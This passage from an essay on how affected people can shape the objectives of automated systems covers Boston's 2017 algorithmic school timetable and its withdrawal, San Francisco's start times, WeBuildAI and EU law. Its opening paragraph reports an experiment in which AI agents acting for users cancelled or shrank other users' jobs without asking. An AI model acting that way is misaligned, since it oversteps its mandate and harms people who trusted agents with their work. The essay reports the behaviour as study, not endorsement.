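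Some agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking. GPT and Qwen models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved a higher total than runs of the same scenario without it. Someone who wants only to maximise the total might therefore approve, as long as the cancelled jobs were worth less than the ones that replaced them. But the users who lost jobs had trusted an agent to look after their work, and nobody compensated them. The comparison between models needs some caution, because a Claude model judged whether the other agents had consented and the researchers did not check its judgments against people's.

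Developers can still defend giving each person their own agent. It can act for one user alone, and that user doesn't have to tell a shared system everything. Many of the failures were also fixable. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents often booked urgent patients for a later day rather than move a routine appointment. When the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, the team's success rate rose from 71% to 95%, well above the coordinator's. For group bookings, the researchers blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages. This fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them unchanged.

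The coordinator also had an advantage it might lack outside an experiment, because the researchers gave it no reason to favour anyone and scored it on how well the whole group did. A company that ran a coordinator for the public could give it a different objective, such as favouring users who pay more or restaurants that pay commission. The result would depend on who owned the coordinator, as Kasy argues about AI in general. Users might be better off with separate agents than with a coordinator that favoured others, even if those agents coordinated badly.

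## Whether those affected can change the objective

Most of the people these systems affect can respond only after someone else has chosen the objective. Kasy argues that they should help choose it, and a few organisations have tried something like this. In 2017 Boston's school district asked thousands of parents, pupils and teachers what a new school timetable should achieve, then used an optimisation program to design one. Families protested so strongly that the district dropped the timetable 15 days after publishing it.

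### Why a later start for teenagers can mean an earlier one for young children

A school's start time affects the bus budget because one bus can serve several schools if they open at different times. Suppose a high school, Oak, and two elementary schools, Elm and Ash, each need ten buses. A bus can serve one school at 7:30, another at 8:30 and a third at 9:30. Each bus costs $100,000 a year, roughly what Boston saved for each bus it later took off the road.

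| Timetable | Oak | Elm | Ash | Buses | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 7:30 | 8:30 | 9:30 | 10 | $1m |
| Swap Oak and Elm | 8:30 | 7:30 | 9:30 | 10 | $1m |
| Move only Oak | 8:30 | 8:30 | 9:30 | 20 | $2m |

The swap gives teenagers another hour in bed at no extra cost to the district, but Elm's children start an hour earlier. Moving only Oak would spare them but cost $1 million a year, or $2,000 per Elm pupil if the school has 500. If the district's objective counts buses and teenagers' sleep but gives no weight to Elm's children, the district will always choose the swap.

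Boston had 125 public schools and also ran buses to more than 80 private and charter schools. District staff planned routes by hand and had no good way to estimate what a new timetable would cost. In *From School Buses to Start Times*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) describe the program they built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) after winning a competition the district held. The program assigns pupils to stops, joins the stops into trips, and draws up several sets of trips for each school, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides. It then picks one set per school so that buses can move on easily from one school to the next. In tests on invented districts, drawing up two sets per school instead of one cut the number of buses by about 20%.

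To choose start times, the program solves

minimise Σ η(α) × c(α, S, t, S′, t′), summed over every goal α and every pair of schools S and S′

Here t and t′ are the times the program gives the two schools, c is how badly that pair of times serves one goal, and η is the weight the district puts on the goal. The only fixed requirement is that every school gets exactly one time. The formula uses pairs because the saving from a bus depends on whether it can get from one school to another. Each pair of trips scores −1 if a bus can begin the second as soon as it finishes the first, and the score rises to 0 as the gap between them grows. The problem is too large to solve exactly, so the program adjusts a few schools at a time, holds the others fixed, and repeats until nothing improves.

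A district can put almost any goal into this formula. Bertsimas and colleagues explored several with Boston, including a penalty for moving a school from its existing time. But according to The Regulatory Review, administrators told the School Committee that other goals had taken priority over "minimizing overall change in the system".

### What the 2017 timetable would have changed

The district first used the program to plan routes for the existing start times. Its routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 under the manual plan. To smooth the transition, the district removed only 50 buses in the first year, which saved almost $5 million. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* reports that the district was still using the program two years later.

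Changing the start times was much harder. After its consultation, the district settled on four main goals: start more high schools after 8:00, send fewer elementary pupils home after 4:00, give priority to schools with many special-needs pupils, and cut spending on buses and put the savings into classrooms. It also wanted to achieve them fairly. The School Committee approved this policy unanimously on 6 December, and the district published each school's new time the next day.

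| | Existing times | New times |
|---|---|---|
| High school pupils starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary pupils leaving after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 10% | Just under half |
| Latino elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 27% | Just under half |
| Black elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 31% | Just under half |

The first two rows come from Bertsimas and colleagues, and the others from the superintendent's figures, as reported by WGBH (2017). *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that 85% of schools would have had a new start time, with a median change of one hour. It puts the yearly saving at $12 million, while Bertsimas and colleagues say up to $18 million.

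Some changes were much larger. According to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017), 17 schools, mostly for younger children, would have opened at least two hours earlier. The Mendell Elementary School would have sent children home at 1:55 instead of 4:10. Patrick Banfield, an attorney with a five-year-old there, said the extra after-school care could cost parents thousands of dollars. If it cost each family $3,000 a year, the total for 4,000 families would equal the $12 million the district expected to save. The district's estimate left out both these costs and the benefit to parents who were glad to have their children home earlier.

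The Henderson School, which teaches pupils with special medical needs alongside other pupils, would have started at 7:15 instead of 8:30. Lucy Karp, a three-year-old pupil who was fed through a tube overnight, took almost two hours to get ready. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile children. But the program treated special needs as one weighted goal among several, so gains elsewhere could outweigh them. A constraint against opening any such school earlier would have protected the Henderson.

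The new times came out on a Thursday night. A petition against them had more than 4,500 signatures by Sunday morning and eventually passed 8,000. More than 80 people signed up to speak at a School Committee meeting the following week, and five city councillors asked for a delay. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he wrote that the timetable had disrupted families more than the district intended.

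### Three accounts of the revolt

The program's designers think it did its job by showing the district the trade-offs of each choice. "The algorithm is not able to make a political decision," Martin told Sparks (2019), in *Less Costly, More Equitable Bus Routes Possible, But Lack Political Will*. Bertsimas and colleagues hoped it would let leaders decide by a standard the community had agreed on, instead of by "the political whims of special interest groups". They have an interest in this account, because Bertsimas started a company that develops such software for other districts, according to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*.

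Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, at first sided with the protesters and co-signed a newspaper article that blamed the city for the goals it had chosen. The article appeared on the day Chang gave in. Ito later met the designers, who showed him a photograph of the protest in which nearly everyone was white, although white families made up only about 15% of the school population. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he concluded that the existing times were unfair mostly to lower-income families, that many of the changes were worse for privileged families, and that families who were happy with the plan had probably paid less attention.

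In a Bay State Banner article that the teachers' union also carried, the Boston Education Justice Alliance argued that the changes would cause some families severe hardship and that the district had never asked parents whether they would support earlier starts for elementary schools. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and two other groups also opposed the plan. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, they pointed out that parents of colour are more likely to have low-paid, inflexible jobs, so early finishes would hurt them more even if they were spread equally.

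### Checking the claims against the data

Ito's account fits the teenagers best. Bertsimas and colleagues found that economically disadvantaged high school pupils were more likely than others to start school before 7:30, so they had more to gain from a later start.

For young children, the plan would have made the racial groups more equal by giving all of them more early starts. The share of white children starting early would have risen by almost 40 percentage points, about twice the rise for Black or Latino children, which supports Ito's view that privileged families lost the most. But most young children in Boston aren't white. If the 15% figure also holds for elementary schools, then for every 1,000 young children, the plan would have given early starts to about 57 more white children and between 145 and 180 more children from other groups. Roughly three quarters of the extra early starters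 would therefore have been children of colour, so the NAACP had good reason to object even though most of the people in the photograph were white.

The two sides also quoted figures for different pupils. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) reports that about 54% of pupils in every major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, compared with 39% of white pupils under the old times. The parents' group QUEST complained in *BPS's Office of Equity statement on start times* that fewer pupils in every racial group would start in that hour. Both are probably right, because the first figure covers pupils of all ages and the second seems to cover only elementary pupils, whose schools moved out of the popular hour as high schools moved into it.

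A later start is not always an advantage. Young children in richer neighbourhoods did start later (the correlation between household income and start time was 0.78), but a very late start means getting home after 4:00, which the district was trying to prevent.

The complaint about consultation is only partly fair. Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017) lists 17 events, survey replies from 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff, and the union's president as a member of the working group. Parents were asked in the survey to score every start time from 7:00 to 9:30, so those with young children could have given 7:15 the lowest mark. But the survey didn't include a question about whether they would accept 7:15 so that teenagers could start later, and families didn't see their own school's time until after the vote.

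The district made little use of the survey answers. Parents at the same school disagreed so much that the district stopped trying to maximise their average satisfaction and pursued its broader goals instead. Schools with more disadvantaged pupils also returned fewer surveys, and Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether poorer families wanted different times for their young children. The claim that poorer families would suffer more is plausible, but it hasn't been measured. The district itself accepted in its equity statement that change might be especially hard for them.

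Whether only politics could settle the matter depends on the trade-off. Bertsimas and colleagues show that each extra point of parental satisfaction could require dozens more buses. But the protests were mostly about sudden, large changes, which a district could limit directly. It could rerun the program with no school's start time allowed to move by more than an hour, and report how much of the saving and how many of the later high school starts remained. If most of both remained, much of the conflict came from the goals the district had chosen, but if little did, the designers were right that somebody had to decide between two groups of children.

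### San Francisco's three start times

In December 2020, San Francisco's school district asked Delarue for help with its own timetable. California had passed a law requiring high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 from 2022, and the district's schools started at as many as 18 different times. Delarue, Lian and Martin describe the project in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue works, the team used a simpler estimate of bus costs so the program could produce a timetable in tens of seconds instead of Boston's 30 minutes. They built it into a spreadsheet where officials could tick the conditions they wanted and see the best timetables that met them. The researchers looked for "good enough" options and left the choice to the district.

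By April 2021 the district had chosen new start times for all 133 schools, at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. The change saved nearly $5.5 million a year. Officials also used the tool to make many nearby elementary schools finish at the same time, so that their teachers could train together. A team that looked only for the cheapest timetable would probably have missed this goal, which was unrelated to buses.

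The abstract reports a survey of about 27,000 parents and staff in 2022, and INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) adds that a majority of the elementary school families and staff approved. Patel (2023), in *Surprise?*, analysed 6,304 responses, so the larger number is probably how many people the district asked. Average satisfaction was 3.26 out of 5. It was 4.09 among parents whose school got their first choice of time and 1.84 among those who got their third. African American families averaged 2.98 and white families 3.24. Adjusting for who replied barely changed the overall average. The result was much better than Boston's, but many families still lost.

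It is hard to tell how much of the difference came from participation. San Francisco's schools were teaching online when the district chose the times, so fewer families had a morning routine to disrupt. The earliest start was 7:50, not 7:15. And under the law, nobody could keep the old high school times just by blocking the new ones.

It is also unclear who took part in San Francisco. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) write in *Let's Have a Conversation* that the Boston plan failed because stakeholders felt excluded, and that parents and principals in San Francisco could explore the options, but UVA Darden describes the spreadsheet as a tool for policymakers. If officials did most of the choosing, San Francisco shows that the people who run a system can improve its objective when they see the alternatives, which is different from giving control to the people affected.

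Drossman and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could replace the spreadsheet. They had language models play parents, principals and other stakeholders, each with hidden preferences, in a simplified version of the problem with ten schools. The agent found a simulated person's best timetable 17% of the time when that person explained everything in one message, and 65% of the time after a conversation about possible timetables. This suggests that a single survey is a poor way to learn what people want. But each simulated person was looking for their own favourite timetable. Even if an agent helped every parent find theirs, a district would still have thousands of parents who want different things.

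### A food-sharing rule built by its users

The non-profit 412 Food Rescue collects surplus food and has volunteers deliver it to organisations such as food pantries. In 2019 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described WeBuildAI, a research project in Pittsburgh in which the non-profit's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations built the rule that recommends where each donation should go. The rule combines their preferences.

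Participants chose between pairs of possible recipients for a donation. The recipients differed in factors such as distance, local poverty and how recently they had received food. A program learned a model of each participant's choices. When a new donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda count combines the rankings. With three recipients, first place earns two points and second place earns one.

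Suppose three volunteers' models rank a nearby pantry first, a school second and a distant shelter third, while two recipients' models rank the school first, the shelter second and the pantry third.

| | Points from volunteers | Points from recipients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| School | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Shelter | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The school wins, although most of the models rank the pantry first. The method favours options that nobody ranks very low, and no single group can block a result.

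In a test on past donations, the rule spread food more fairly than the staff had, without making deliveries less efficient. Building it also exposed inconsistencies in the staff's decisions. Participation changed the objective, apparently for the better. But participants chose to give staff the largest say, and staff still made the final decision on each donation. The stakes were also lower than in Boston. A pantry that misses one delivery may get the next, so losses can even out over time, whereas a family whose school opens at 7:15 is affected every school day.

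### What the law requires

In both cities and in Pittsburgh, the organisation in charge decided how much say to give people. European law gives some people a right to information or consultation, but seldom a right to change the objective.

Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a person who faces a fully automated decision with serious effects can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it, challenge it and have a human review it. An organisation planning high-risk use of personal data must also seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate", which gives it wide discretion not to consult them.

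The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who work through apps. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. A platform must tell workers which decisions it automates, the main factors the system considers and their relative importance. That comes close to publishing the weights in the objective. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before they introduce such a system or change it substantially, and large platforms must pay for an expert to advise the representatives. The directive would help an Uber driver in Amsterdam but not one in London, and even in Amsterdam the company can go ahead despite objections. German works councils have a stronger right, because an employer that wants to introduce technology that can monitor staff needs the council's agreement or a ruling from a conciliation board.

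The EU's AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on them, and lets people ask for an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone many of them to December 2027, so the GDPR matters more for now.

These laws would probably have done little for Boston's parents even if they had lived in Europe. Most of the rights belong to workers or to individuals a system makes decisions about. A timetable is one decision for a whole school, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses in education covers uses such as admissions and marking, but not start times.

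### Correction or veto

Boston's protesters exposed a real fault in the objective, which gave too little weight to sudden changes in family life and failed to protect the Henderson school. But they stopped the plan to change school start times instead of correcting it. The district lost the savings and kept its old timetable, under which three quarters of high school pupils started before 8:00 and Black children were three times as likely as white children to have an early start at elementary school.

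People's influence can depend more on their power than on the merit of their objection. In Amsterdam, the council of benefit recipients objected to the fraud algorithm before its trial, for reasons that turned out to be largely right, but the city went ahead anyway. Boston's parents could fill a public meeting and worry the mayor. Parents facing a 1:55 finish knew exactly what they would lose, while those who gained from the plan had less reason to turn up because the benefits of more sleep and cheaper buses were spread across the city.

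A veto is most likely when people see the result only at the end and can win by keeping things as they are. A district could change both conditions by publishing several complete timetables before any vote, including the existing one, and showing what each would mean for every school, for teenagers' sleep and for the budget. Ito suggests deliberative polling, in which a representative group of residents spends several days debating the options. This would give more weight to families who neither answer surveys nor have time to protest.

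A representative group could still vote to put most of the burden on a small minority, so the district would need to set limits beforehand, such as a maximum change for any school and an exemption for medically fragile children. Within those limits, families who disliked a timetable could ask the district to weight disruption differently, and the district could show everyone the trade-offs.
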